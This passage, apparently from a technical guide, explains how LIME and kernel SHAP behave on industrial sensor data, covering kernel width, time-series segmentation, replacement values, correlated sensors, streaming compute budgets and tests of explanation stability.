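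Between two edges, the opposite problem arises because the explanation stays the same when perhaps it should change. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* tested this with a model of wine quality and found no difference beyond sampling noise between explanations of different inputs from the same set of bins. If the Salem band from 90.56 to 107.91 °F were a LIME bin, a bearing that warmed from 91 to 107 °F would get the same explanation throughout, provided the other channels stayed in their bins, even if the fault probability climbed steadily. Narrower bins reduce this effect but create more edges.

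### How the kernel width can change a sign

The kernel width starts to matter when features interact. Suppose a high pressure reading raises the fault probability by 0.3 while a valve stays in its present bin, but lowers it by 0.2 when the valve is in any other. The coefficient for pressure is a weighted average of these two effects. With four bins and a very large width, the valve stays in its bin in a quarter of the samples, so the coefficient is 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.075. With a width of 0.5, the samples that keep the valve in its bin carry 71% of the weight, and the coefficient is +0.16, which has the correct sign for the machine's present state. The sign changes at a width of about 0.85.

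*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* found such a reversal for one feature of its wine model. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) tested a random forest on German credit data. When they halved the width from the median distance between data points, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. They don't mention using the same random draws for both widths, so some of these coefficients may be close to zero and would also change sign between two runs at the same width. Still, if halving the width changes the sign of a top feature's coefficient, an engineer has good reason not to act on its direction.

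An often-cited result about the width doesn't apply to the default package. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed a simplified version of LIME that weights samples by the distance between raw readings. For the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features have equally steep effects. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished. The default procedure instead weights samples by how many bins changed, and there the width has no such effect on a linear model.

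Shrinking the width makes LIME more local but leaves few samples with much weight. With seven columns and four bins, the weights of 5,000 samples add up to about 2,600 at the default width and about 3 at a width of 0.5, where the explanation depends on a handful of samples. The ridge penalty, which is negligible at the default width, would also cut the coefficients by more than half at 0.5.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* states that all coefficients approach zero as the kernel width approaches zero. This conflicts with its formula for linear models, which doesn't contain the width. The coefficients probably vanish in its experiments because of the ridge penalty, which the formula leaves out.

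The advice on choosing a width also conflicts. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths and considers the default satisfactory, mainly because the reversals seem to occur at small widths. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a highly nonlinear model needs a small width, and that researchers still disagree about how to choose the width. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes, since a large width gives a repeatable description of the model's average behaviour, while a small one gives a noisier description of its behaviour near the input being explained.

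### How kernel SHAP differs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced kernel SHAP, a method for estimating SHAP values. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate to rows of ones and zeros by weighted least squares. It differs mainly in how it weights the rows and in not using bins. A 1 means the feature keeps its exact value, and a 0 means a value from a set of background data replaces it.

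For a sample that keeps k of M features, the weight is

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With seven features, a sample that keeps one or six of them has a weight of 0.143, and a sample that keeps three or four has a weight of 0.014. LIME's weights rise steadily with the number of features kept, whereas these are highest at both ends. For samples that keep all the features or none, the formula gives infinite weights. In practice, the software imposes two exact conditions instead: the surrogate must equal the model's output at the input, and its intercept must equal the average output over the background data. The SHAP values therefore always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

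Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only coefficients with three properties. First, the coefficients together match the model's output at the input. Second, features missing from the input get a coefficient of zero. Third, the coefficients are consistent: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features, that feature's coefficient doesn't fall. LIME's sample weights don't produce Shapley values, so its explanations lack the first property, the third or both.

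For a linear model with independent features, kernel SHAP gives λ(x − mean). In the table of inputs, this value changes smoothly with the reading and is zero at the average, so noise around the average changes it only slightly. With binning off, LIME gives the same value for every input, λ times the standard deviation of the reference data. This value measures how strongly the model responds to the feature, but doesn't show whether a reading was high or low.

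Kernel SHAP also does better on the two pumps. For the hot pump, vibration and temperature each get 0.47, which together with the baseline of 0.06 gives the correct output of 1. For the cold pump, vibration gets 0.09 and temperature −0.16. The value for vibration is much smaller than LIME's 0.24, but it isn't zero because SHAP also averages over combinations with a replaced temperature, so it is not purely local either. Amoukou and Brunel prove more generally that when a model applies different linear formulas in different regions, a feature can get a nonzero Shapley value even if the formula for the input's own region doesn't contain it.

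The requirement that SHAP values add up may also make them more sensitive to how a feature is represented. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on census data and then, without retraining it, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin. Across six ways of binning, the SHAP value for age always moved by more than it did between reruns. LIME's coefficient did so in only two of the six, partly because LIME varied more between runs. Patel suggests that any change in the model's output has to show up in some SHAP value, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. SHAP's larger response may be correct, since the model did receive different inputs. A plant that rounds its sensor logs makes a similar change, and should compare the size of SHAP values only between records with the same rounding. Rankings were more stable in Patel's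 test, where the top three features typically stayed the same for both methods.

### Assumptions and practical settings

The formula for LIME's coefficients assumes a bounded model output, continuous features, equally likely bins, no ridge penalty, no feature selection and an input within the range of the reference data. Most of these assumptions, including the one about the ridge penalty, matter little at the default settings, and a model that outputs a probability always meets the first. If a valve is closed in most of the records, its bins are not equally likely and the factor p/(p − 1) is wrong, but the coefficient is still the average output with the feature kept minus the average with it changed. Feature selection mostly hides some coefficients without altering the rest, because LIME draws the features independently. An input outside the reference range is a more serious exception,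 because the theorem doesn't cover it.

It is harder to judge from the theorem how many samples are enough. For seven columns, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the coefficients lie within 0.1 of the formula would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ samples, but this is a very loose worst-case bound. In the paper's experiments with 10 and 20 features, 5,000 samples were enough for the average coefficients to match the formula closely.

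The default width is a sensible starting point for a plant, as long as engineers read the result as an average over much of the reference data. An engineer who wants to know what drives a particular alarm can reduce the width, but should also raise the number of samples. It is also worth repeating the explanation at half and double the width, and ignoring the direction of any feature whose coefficient changes sign.

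Similarly, if a reading lies within the sensor's noise of a bin edge, the operator should see the explanations from both sides of the edge. Turning binning off avoids the jumps at bin edges, but it doesn't guarantee a better surrogate. In Patel's experiment, the median weighted R² was 0.545 without bins and about 0.62 with them. Kernel SHAP is the better choice when the contributions have to add up to the model's output, for example when a report divides a risk score among sensors.

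## Applying LIME to sensor windows and data streams

Many industrial models take as input a window of recent readings from several channels. An hour of data from seven sensors that report once a minute contains 420 readings. If the lime package treats each reading as a separate column, its default sampling changes about 315 of them in a typical perturbed sample, and a bearing's temperature in that sample jumps between hot and cold from one minute to the next.

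To get a more useful explanation, the user has to decide what counts as one feature, what to put in its place when LIME removes it, and how to measure an altered window's similarity to the original.

### Choosing the unit of explanation

The number of features in the seven-sensor hour depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Single reading | 420 |
| One minute, all channels together | 60 |
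| Ten-minute segment of one channel | 42 |
| Frequency band of one channel, with five bands each | 35 |
| Summary statistic, with three per channel | 21 |
| Whole channel | 7 |
| Ten-minute segment, all channels together | 6 |

Single readings are usually too fine to use as LIME features because neighbouring readings carry nearly the same information. Changing one reading therefore rarely affects the model's output, and that reading's coefficient is hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

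Knab and colleagues describe summary statistics over a rolling window, such as moving averages and trends, as a common choice for time series. If the model takes these statistics as inputs, the ordinary procedure for tables applies. If it takes the raw window, the user also has to write a function that turns an altered statistic back into a signal, for example by shifting a whole channel up or down to change its average.

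Time segments show when something important happened. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series, using four classifiers and five datasets ranging from hand gestures to the brightness of stars. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than how the boundaries were placed. Equal-length segments usually did as well as the alternatives or better, partly because the more elaborate methods often produced nearly equal segments. The comparison used SHAP, but equal segments seem a sensible starting point for LIME too.

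A long segment may get a large value simply because it contains more data. Papadeas and colleagues therefore divide each segment's value by its length before plotting it on a time axis. A value of 0.30 for a 30-minute segment becomes 0.01 per minute, while 0.20 for a five-minute segment becomes 0.04 per minute. This correction improved the scores in most cases where the segments differed in length.

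In a batch process, dividing the sensor data by known stages may work better than using equal lengths or letting an algorithm choose the boundaries. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, make a similar argument about event logs from business processes. They consider single events too small a unit for explanation and whole cases too large, so they split each case where one activity unexpectedly follows another. A plant could take its boundaries from the controller's record of when filling, heating and draining began.

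Treating each sensor channel as a single feature suits an engineer who wants to know which sensor to check and doesn't need to know when it mattered. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes a version of SHAP that treats all past values of one variable as a single unit. This avoids splitting the credit for one variable among dozens of time steps.

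### When the important pattern fills the window

A fault in a rotating machine may appear as a vibration at a particular frequency. The vibration lasts the whole window, so no short segment contains all of it. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (Rezaei, Halev and Liu, 2025) shows that LIME can badly misrepresent such a pattern.

Researchers trained neural networks on artificial series in which either a short shape of 20 time steps or a dominant sine wave identified the class. For a sample with the sine wave, a single LIME run highlighted only a few time steps, although the wave ran through the entire window. When they combined the results of 100 LIME runs with different random seeds, the explanation showed the whole wave.

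The cause was a limit on the number of features. The study used the Captum library's version of LIME, which tends to produce surrogates with few time steps. When hundreds of steps matter about equally, each run selects a different handful, so combining the runs recovers the pattern. If only a few steps matter, every run should select the same ones, and combining them changes little. The lime package's default limit of ten features could hide a long vibration in the same way.

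The remedy multiplies the number of queries by 100, and the published example uses a single artificial sample. Raising the limit on features takes less computation, so it is worth trying first. Another option is to use frequency bands as the units. Rezaei and colleagues do this by putting an inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into a signal, in front of the model. LIME then alters the frequencies while the model still receives an ordinary window, so the method needs no access to the model's internals.

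They also tested whether explanations in time and in frequency could refer to the same pattern. A signal cannot be concentrated in both time and frequency. In the simplest version of this rule, the number of nonzero time steps multiplied by the number of nonzero frequencies must be at least the length of the window. Ten time steps and ten frequencies therefore cannot describe the same pattern in a window of 500 steps. Using a version of the rule that tolerates small values, they found that LIME's explanations broke the limit for at least 64% of the samples in every test, even when a sample contained only one pattern. They attributed this to LIME's tendency to select few features and left its results out of their analysis. A few isolated spikes in a LIME explanation of a vibration signal may have the same cause.

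### Replacing what LIME removes

The user can fill a removed segment in several ways, and each one corresponds to a different question about the machine.

| Replacement | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the reading had been zero? | Zero may mean something, such as a stopped motor |
| Average | What if the reading had stayed at its average? | A flat line can look like a stuck sensor |
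| Random noise | What if the level had been similar but the pattern had disappeared? | Real temperatures and levels do not jump about |
| Straight line between the segment's ends | What if the reading had changed steadily? | A slow trend survives, so LIME may miss its importance |
| Part of a healthy record | What if the machine had been running normally? | The record may come from a different load or season |

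Zero and the average are the same if the plant standardises its data so that each channel has a mean of zero. Papadeas and colleagues found little difference between them on most datasets, but where the difference was large, they judged the average better. Even in those cases the evidence is mixed, since for one gesture classifier the average scored better on one of their two quality measures and zero on the other. They also tried random samples from the training data, which improved the results slightly but took much more computation.

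Replacing parts of the window with data from a healthy record usually comes closest to answering an operator's question about an alarm. The record should come from a time when the machine was under a similar load. Otherwise, the explanation may mostly reflect the difference in load. A simple check is to replace the whole window with the healthy record and run the model on it. If the model still predicts a fault, the record is a poor reference. The plant also has to update its reference records as the data drift.

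LEFTIST, an early adaptation of LIME to time series, can replace a segment with a straight line, a constant or a segment from another record. Skandali (2026) reports in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification* that LEFTIST's developers found random segments from other records the most effective overall. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* trains a generative model to produce replacements that resemble real data. This requires enough data to train a second model, which a plant may not have for a rare fault.

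### What counts as near

LIME's usual weights depend on how many features have changed. With time segments, this means that removing a five-minute segment counts as much as removing a thirty-minute one. Measuring the distance between the signals avoids that problem, but the result depends on how the distance measure accounts for time.

Suppose a window contains one pressure spike (0, 0, 4, 0, 0). One altered copy has the same spike a step later (0, 0, 0, 4, 0), and another has a weaker spike at the original time (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). The Euclidean distance from the original is 5.7 for the delayed copy and 2 for the weaker one. Dynamic time warping, which can stretch parts of a series to line up similar values, gives 0 for the delayed copy and 2 for the weaker one, so which copy is nearer depends on the distance measure.

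Time warping makes sense if a surge means the same thing wherever it falls in the window, but it is a poor choice if the delay is the symptom, as with a valve that opens late. García-García and colleagues also ask whether "local" should refer to neighbouring moments or to moments with a similar history. For most alarms, similar operating conditions seem more relevant than closeness in time, since a machine can change state within a minute.

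### TS-MULE

Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, adapted LIME to models that forecast a series. TS-MULE applies the usual LIME procedure to segments of the window and fits the surrogate to the forecasts. The replacement can be zero, the mean or an inverted version of the values. There are six ways of making the segments:

- Uniform segments all have the same length.
- Exponential segments grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the most recent one covers more than half the window.
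- Slope segmentation first computes a matrix profile, which records how far each short stretch of the series is from the most similar stretch elsewhere. It then places boundaries where this distance changes most sharply.
- Bins-min and bins-max group stretches whose matrix-profile distances are similar. They differ in whether a reading that falls into two groups goes to the one with the lower or the higher distance.
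- SAX segmentation divides the range of values into bands and starts a new segment whenever the series enters another band. It begins with three bands and adds more until there are roughly as many segments as the user wants.

SAX is probably the easiest of the data-driven methods to explain to an operator. A temperature that stays low, rises to a middle band and then becomes high would form three segments.

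Schlegel and colleagues tested TS-MULE on two sets of air-quality data and one of road traffic, with three types of neural network. They replaced the readings that TS-MULE ranked highest with zeros and measured how much the forecast error changed. They then divided this change by the change after replacing readings at random positions, so a score below 1 is worse than random. For example, if the error rose by 60% in the targeted test and by 20% in the random one, the score would be 3.

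Uniform segments worked well on the air-quality windows of 24 time steps. On the traffic windows of 72 time steps, slope segmentation scored 3.39 with a convolutional network and 9.29 with a recurrent one. Exponential segments scored only 0.55 and 0.62 there, possibly because a single coefficient had to cover most of the window. SAX was the most dependable, scoring from 1.10 to 8.00 across all nine combinations of data and network.

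The score uses the size of the change in error but ignores its direction, so a replacement that improved the forecast would also count in TS-MULE's favour. The results cover only replacement by zeros. *PAX-TS (2025)*, a newer method for explaining forecasts, also perturbs parts of the window but explains them at several levels of detail.

### LIMESegment

*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) is designed for models that classify a series, such as a heartbeat or a machine's condition. It changes all three of the choices described above.

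LIMESegment finds segments by sliding a short, fixed-length window along the series. For each position, it finds the stretch elsewhere in the series that correlates most strongly with the window. Neighbouring positions belong together if their best matches are also neighbours, and a break in this pattern suggests a boundary. Lecture notes from the University of Würzburg describe a further step that compares the ratio of mean to standard deviation on either side of a possible boundary. The user sets the final number of segments.

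LIMESegment replaces removed segments with an estimate of the signal's background. To get this estimate, it breaks the series into frequencies over time, picks the frequency band that is strong and varies least, and turns that band back into a signal. For a machine with a steady hum, the replacement would keep the hum and remove the rest.

LIMESegment then weights each altered series by its time-warping distance from the original and fits a ridge regression to the rows of ones and zeros. Sivill and Flach report that it outperformed earlier adaptations of LIME on a variety of classification tasks. According to the Würzburg notes, however, no one has analyzed LIMESegment theoretically, so it has no counterpart to the formulas for tabular LIME.

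Later tests show that the results depend strongly on the number of boundaries. Skandali reversed the order of the readings in LIMESegment's top segment and measured the average change in the predicted class's probability. For coffee samples, the change fell from 0.204 with three boundaries to 0.001 with fifteen. For strawberry products, it rose from 0.151 with five boundaries to 0.295 with ten, then fell to 0.233 with fifteen. Part of the fall is expected, because more boundaries mean shorter segments, and reversing a short segment changes less of the signal. But in two of Skandali's examples, changing the number of boundaries also produced top segments that didn't overlap, so an operator would have looked at a different part of the record.

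The background replacement can fail on mixed sensor data. *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection* (Richards, 2023), an undergraduate project, extended LIMESegment to several channels from wearable devices. The replacement looked plausible for heart rate, but it added jagged noise to a smooth measure of energy and produced step counts during sleep. It also produced meaningless values for a channel that could only be "asleep" or "awake". Plants have similar channels, such as tank levels, item counters and valve positions, and each type probably needs its own replacement method.

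Richards also added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the standardised inputs, and every explanation changed. Noise that small is unlikely to have much changed how the model used the inputs, so the changes more likely came from LIMESegment's random sampling and its choice of segment boundaries.

### Correlated sensors and impossible states

LIME's independent sampling does the most harm when the sensors are physically linked, because some perturbed samples then describe states the plant cannot reach, such as high flow through a closed valve. The training data contain no examples of these states, so the model's output for them can be almost anything, but LIME still fits the surrogate to those outputs.

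Suppose a valve is open in half of the reference records, and the flow is high in a quarter of them, always with the valve open. A model gives these fault probabilities:

| Valve | Flow | Can occur | Fault probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | High | Yes | 0.05 |
| Open | Not high | Yes | 0.05 |
| Closed | Not high | Yes | 0.05 |
| Closed | High | No | 0.90 |

When LIME draws the two features independently, one sample in eight has high flow through the closed valve. With a very large kernel width, the model's average output is 0.475 when the flow is high and 0.05 when it isn't. If LIME explains a normal window with an open valve and high flow, the coefficient for high flow is therefore about 0.43. An operator would read this as strong evidence for a fault, even though the model gives a fault probability of 0.05 in every state the plant can reach.

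The coefficient does describe how the model behaves. The "impossible" combination could appear in the data if a flow sensor failed or an attacker falsified the valve's position. For an intrusion detector, that combination may be what should trigger an alarm, but an engineer diagnosing machines with working sensors will usually want to exclude such samples.

Correlated features seem to be a general problem for explanation methods. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on artificial data with known correct explanations and found that correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. LIME's results suffered most as the number of features grew.

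Even when LIME replaces values with real readings, it can still create unrealistic combinations, such as a high flow from one record with a closed valve from another. A simple improvement is to treat closely linked sensors as one unit and take all their replacement values from the same record, but the explanation can then no longer separate the valve's effect from the flow's.

### A remedy tested on a radar

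*Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2025) kept the correlated features separate and used a second model to predict some of them from the rest. Its simulated radar can track up to five targets. In each 2.5-second cycle, a neural network sets how long the radar spends on each target, and the remaining time is used to scan the sky.

The network has 16 inputs. Ten are the targets' coordinates, five are tracking costs, which measure the uncertainty about each target's position, and one is a penalty that keeps the radar within its time budget. Distant targets are harder to track, so their tracking costs tend to be higher. Ordinary LIME would ignore this link and create samples in which a distant target has a very low tracking cost.

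The modified method, DL-LIME, works as follows:

1. Run the radar in varied conditions and record the inputs.
2. Train a small neural network on these records to predict the five costs from the other 11 inputs.
3. To explain a decision, add random noise to those 11 inputs only.
4. Use the small network to fill in the five costs for each altered sample.
5. Query the radar's decision model on 10,000 such samples and fit the surrogate as ordinary LIME does.

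| | Ordinary LIME | DL-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the surrogate | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| Seconds per decision | 0.42 | 1.70 |
| Radar's performance with the surrogate in control | 40,100 | 44,900 |

DL-LIME reduced the error by 14% but took four times as long. The paper gives no unit for the error. If it is in seconds, even 1.95 is very large, because the radar can spend at most 2.5 seconds on a target. The performance figures are also hard to interpret as evidence of a good explanation, because a perfect imitation would have matched the original decision model's score of 43,900, and the DL-LIME surrogate did better than that.

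The approach needs care when the alarm concerns a broken relationship between sensors. Suppose the model reports a fault because a bearing is hotter than expected for its load. A second network trained on healthy data would fill in a normal temperature for every sample, so LIME would never test the unusual value that caused the alarm. One possible fix is to treat the difference between the actual and predicted temperatures as a separate feature, which LIME can keep or remove.

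### When to explain a data stream

On a live stream, engineers also have to decide which predictions to explain. Explaining only the alarms helps operators when they need it, but cannot show why the model missed a fault. Also explaining some normal predictions on a schedule gives engineers a baseline for comparison. Explaining every prediction would let them follow changes continuously, but would take much more computation.

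A budget makes the difference clear. Suppose a plant has 200 pumps and its model scores each of them every ten seconds, which makes 20 predictions a second. The server can process 10,000 windows a second, and 1% of the predictions are alarms. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples, the load would be:

| What the plant explains | Explanations per second | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction | 20 | 100,000 |
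| Every alarm | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| One prediction per pump per hour | 0.06 | 278 |

Explaining every prediction would take ten times the server's capacity. Explaining only the alarms and the hourly scheduled predictions would use about 13% of it. Combining 100 runs for each alarm, as in the sine-wave experiment, would again require 100,000 queries a second.

Alarms can come in bursts that an average doesn't show. If a dip in the power supply set off alarms on all 200 pumps at once, explaining them would take a million queries and about 100 seconds. The plant should therefore decide in advance which machines' alarms to explain first. A pump that stays in alarm for an hour also produces 360 nearly identical alarms, so it would usually be enough to explain the first one, and another only when the pump's condition changes. *Raising the ClaSS of Streaming Time Series Segmentation* (Ermshaus, Schäfer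 and Leser, 2023) addresses how to divide a stream, as it arrives, into segments that match the states of a process. The start of a new segment could trigger a new explanation.

Coarser units can reduce the number of queries far more than a clever schedule can. If each unit is a whole channel with a fixed replacement, seven channels allow only 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so drawing 5,000 samples would send the same windows to the model repeatedly. Querying each combination once takes 128 queries and removes the randomness of sampling. Explaining every prediction in the example would then take 2,560 queries a second, about a quarter of the server's capacity. The default of 5,000 samples is enough to query every combination of up to 12 units, since 2¹² is 4,096. An engineer could explain the seven channels first and then divide the top two into six segments each, for a total of 4,224 queries.

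For larger numbers of units, Skandali describes a SHAP method that compares one segment at a time with the rest of the window. It needs two queries for each segment and two more for the whole window, or 86 for the 42 channel segments in the earlier table. The method saves queries but cannot show that two particular segments matter only in combination. A reusable explainer such as TRUST XAI does most of its computation before the alarm, which leaves less to do once the alarm occurs.

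Some models retain information from previous readings. Skandali notes that changing only the latest reading can miss the influence of earlier ones. For these models, LIME has to alter the stored window and rerun the model on the whole window for every sample, which makes each query slower.

Overlapping windows can also make an explanation appear to change when nothing new has happened. If a one-hour window moves forward every minute and LIME always cuts it into six equal segments, a brief temperature spike will drift from one segment to the next. Fixing the boundaries to the clock, for example at 10:00 and 10:10, keeps the spike in the same segment until it leaves the window.

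## Testing whether an explanation repeats

An operator who opens the same alarm twice may see two different lists of sensors. The difference may come from LIME's random draws, a small change in the readings, or a new version of the model. Knab and colleagues list all three as causes of instability and note that the user often can't tell which is responsible. A plant therefore needs a separate test for each.

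### Rerunning on the same input

In the rerun test, the input, the model, the reference data and the settings all stay the same, and only the random draws differ.

1. Pick about 50 past predictions, including alarms, normal readings and cases close to the alarm threshold.
2. Explain each prediction 20 times, with a different random seed each time.
3. Compute how well the 20 explanations of each prediction agree.
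4. Look at the predictions with the worst agreement as well as the average.

The numbers 50 and 20 follow the larger experiments in *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021). With 5,000 samples per run, the test takes five million queries, or about eight minutes on a server that processes 10,000 windows a second. Fewer runs may be enough, since *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability score for LIME depended little on the number of runs, although with five runs the features of one dataset looked easier to tell apart than they were.

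Fixing the random seed in daily use makes every explanation repeat exactly. But the operator then sees one arbitrary draw and cannot tell how much other draws would have differed.

### Measuring agreement

The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose the top five features in one run are vibration, bearing temperature, motor current, flow and pressure, and a second run has speed instead of pressure. The lists share four of six features, so the overlap is 4/6, or about 0.67. For 20 runs, the score is the average over all 190 pairs. Some papers report the Jaccard distance instead, which is 1 minus the overlap. The overlap ignores order, so Zhou and colleagues compute it separately for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to five.

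Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two other measures in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. One, the variables stability index (VSI), is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. For the two lists above it is 4/5, or 80%, so a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 and a VSI of 80% can describe the same result.

Both scores are inflated when there are few features to choose from. If LIME picked five of the seven Salem features at random, the average VSI would be 71% and the average Jaccard overlap 0.57. For five features out of 30, random picks would average only 17% and 0.10. With a small set of sensors, comparing the top one or two features, or the whole ranking, makes more sense.

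The coefficients stability index (CSI) compares the sizes of the coefficients. For each feature, it computes a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in every run that selected the feature. The feature's score is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and the CSI is the average score over all features. The CSI and VSI can lead to different conclusions. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) compared the toolkit's version of LIME with the standard package on a credit-scoring model. There was no noticeable difference in VSI, but the CSI was 72% for the toolkit's version and 63% to 65% for the standard one.

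Wide intervals overlap easily, so the CSI can be high even when the coefficients vary a lot between runs. If the intervals had the right width, more than 99% of pairs would overlap however noisy the coefficients were. A low CSI therefore means that the coefficients vary more than the formula predicts. One reason is that the formula counts every perturbed sample in full, even if it has almost no weight. With seven columns, four bins and a kernel width of 0.5, 5,000 samples are equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones. The standard deviation of each coefficient across runs is easier to interpret, and the rerun test already provides the data for it.

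Kendall's W compares complete rankings. For m runs that each rank n features, add up each feature's ranks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Suppose two runs rank vibration first, temperature second and current third, while a third run swaps temperature and current. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, with a mean of 6, so the squared deviations sum to S = 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 and W = 168/216 = 0.78. Identical rankings give a W of 1, and random rankings from m runs give 1/m on average, which is 0.1 for ten runs. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), LIME's W, computed from ten runs per image, averaged 0.889 over 100 images. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead averages the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of runs. Without ties, this equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so the two measures contain the same information.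 Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *BayLIME* that W cannot distinguish runs that rank the features identically but give them different coefficients.

### Changing the input slightly

For the second test, an engineer estimates each sensor's noise from a period of steady running and adds random noise of that size to about 20 copies of the input. The engineer sets aside any copy that noticeably changes the model's output, because its explanation should change too. The engineer then explains the original and the remaining copies with the same random seeds and compares the results.

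Patel recommends first measuring how much an explanation varies between reruns, then using that variation as a floor for judging any other change. Without that floor, LIME would have seemed to respond to all six ways of binning in Patel's experiment instead of only two.

With LIME's default bins, a poor score mostly means that noise often pushes readings across a bin edge, so moving the edges is the first remedy to try.

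### Retraining the model

For the third test, the plant trains about ten versions of the model on the same data with different random seeds. If it normally retrains every month, it can also include versions trained on successive months. It should compare explanations only between versions of similar accuracy, and only for inputs on which they give the same diagnosis. The reference data must stay the same, or the bin edges will also move. Averaging several LIME runs for each version removes most of the sampling noise.

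If the top-five lists overlap by 0.95 between reruns but only 0.60 between model versions, retraining accounts for most of the disagreement. If the overlap between reruns is also only 0.60, the engineer needs more samples before drawing any conclusion about retraining.

Low agreement between versions may arise because they reach the same diagnosis in different ways, as the different Salem models may, rather than because of a fault in LIME. Zhou and colleagues note that even networks of the same type can rely on different correlations in the data when trained from different random starting values.

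### How much LIME varies

The best-known demonstration that explanations can change between reruns uses medical data. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees on 569 breast-tumour records with 30 features. They explained one prediction 100 times, each time using 1,000 samples and selecting five features with Lasso. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations.

They also trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a series step by step, to predict sepsis from 24 hourly values of 25 variables. They compared LIME with their variant, S-LIME, which keeps adding samples until its choice of features passes a statistical test. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap over 20 runs.

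| Top features compared | Forest: LIME | Forest: S-LIME | Network, patient A: LIME | Patient A: S-LIME | Network, patient B: LIME | Patient B: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

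For the forest, LIME always found the same top two features but didn't always rank the same one first. An overlap of 0.61 corresponds to one feature ranking first in 15 runs and the other in five. For the network, the lists had little in common. Over 50 patients, LIME's average overlap fell from 0.54 for the top feature to 0.34 for the top five. For 50 tumour records, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.90.

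The comparison gives S-LIME an advantage, because LIME used 1,000 samples, a fifth of the package's default, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the network. The experiment shows that 1,000 samples are far too few to choose among 600 separate readings, but not that S-LIME would beat LIME with an equal number of samples.

The repeatability of LIME's explanations also depends on the type of model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the forest with a support-vector classifier, LIME's overlap for the top five features dropped to 0.18. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored LIME's explanations as more stable for random forests than for boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's VSI tended to be lower for datasets with longer event sequences. The correlation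 was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for boosted trees. For long sensor windows, it is therefore sensible to try larger units, such as whole channels, before any special version of LIME.

### Using more samples, or better ones

S-LIME automates the choice of sample size. Lasso adds features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with the part of the model's output that the surrogate doesn't yet reproduce. S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates and accepts the leader only if

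c₁ − c₂ > z · s · √(2/n)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two estimated correlations, s is the standard deviation of the difference between them for a single sample, and n is the number of samples. The factor of 2 allows for the noise in both the current run and a hypothetical rerun. For a 5% error rate, z is 1.645.

If the test fails, S-LIME uses the p-value to estimate how many samples would be enough and starts again with that many. With 1,000 samples, a p-value of 0.2 leads to about 3,800 samples and a p-value of 0.4 to about 42,000. Two equally important features would keep the process going indefinitely, so the user has to set a maximum.

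At 10,000 queries a second, an S-LIME explanation with a maximum of 100,000 samples can take up to ten seconds, compared with half a second for an ordinary LIME run of 5,000 samples. Averaging 20 ordinary runs takes the same ten seconds and also shows how much the coefficients vary, but S-LIME can stop early on easy cases.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) make better use of each sample. They trace much of LIME's instability on images to tiny sample weights. With LIME's default kernel width for images and 20 segments, a sample that keeps half the segments has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and removing just one segment lowers the weight to about 10⁻⁷. Nearly all the samples therefore have almost no effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero.

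One version of GLIME builds the weights into the sampling by drawing samples close to the input more often and then weighting all samples equally. It approaches the same explanation as LIME, but much faster. On 100 photographs, it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples, while LIME's overlap was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000. The method needs a different sampling procedure but no extra queries.

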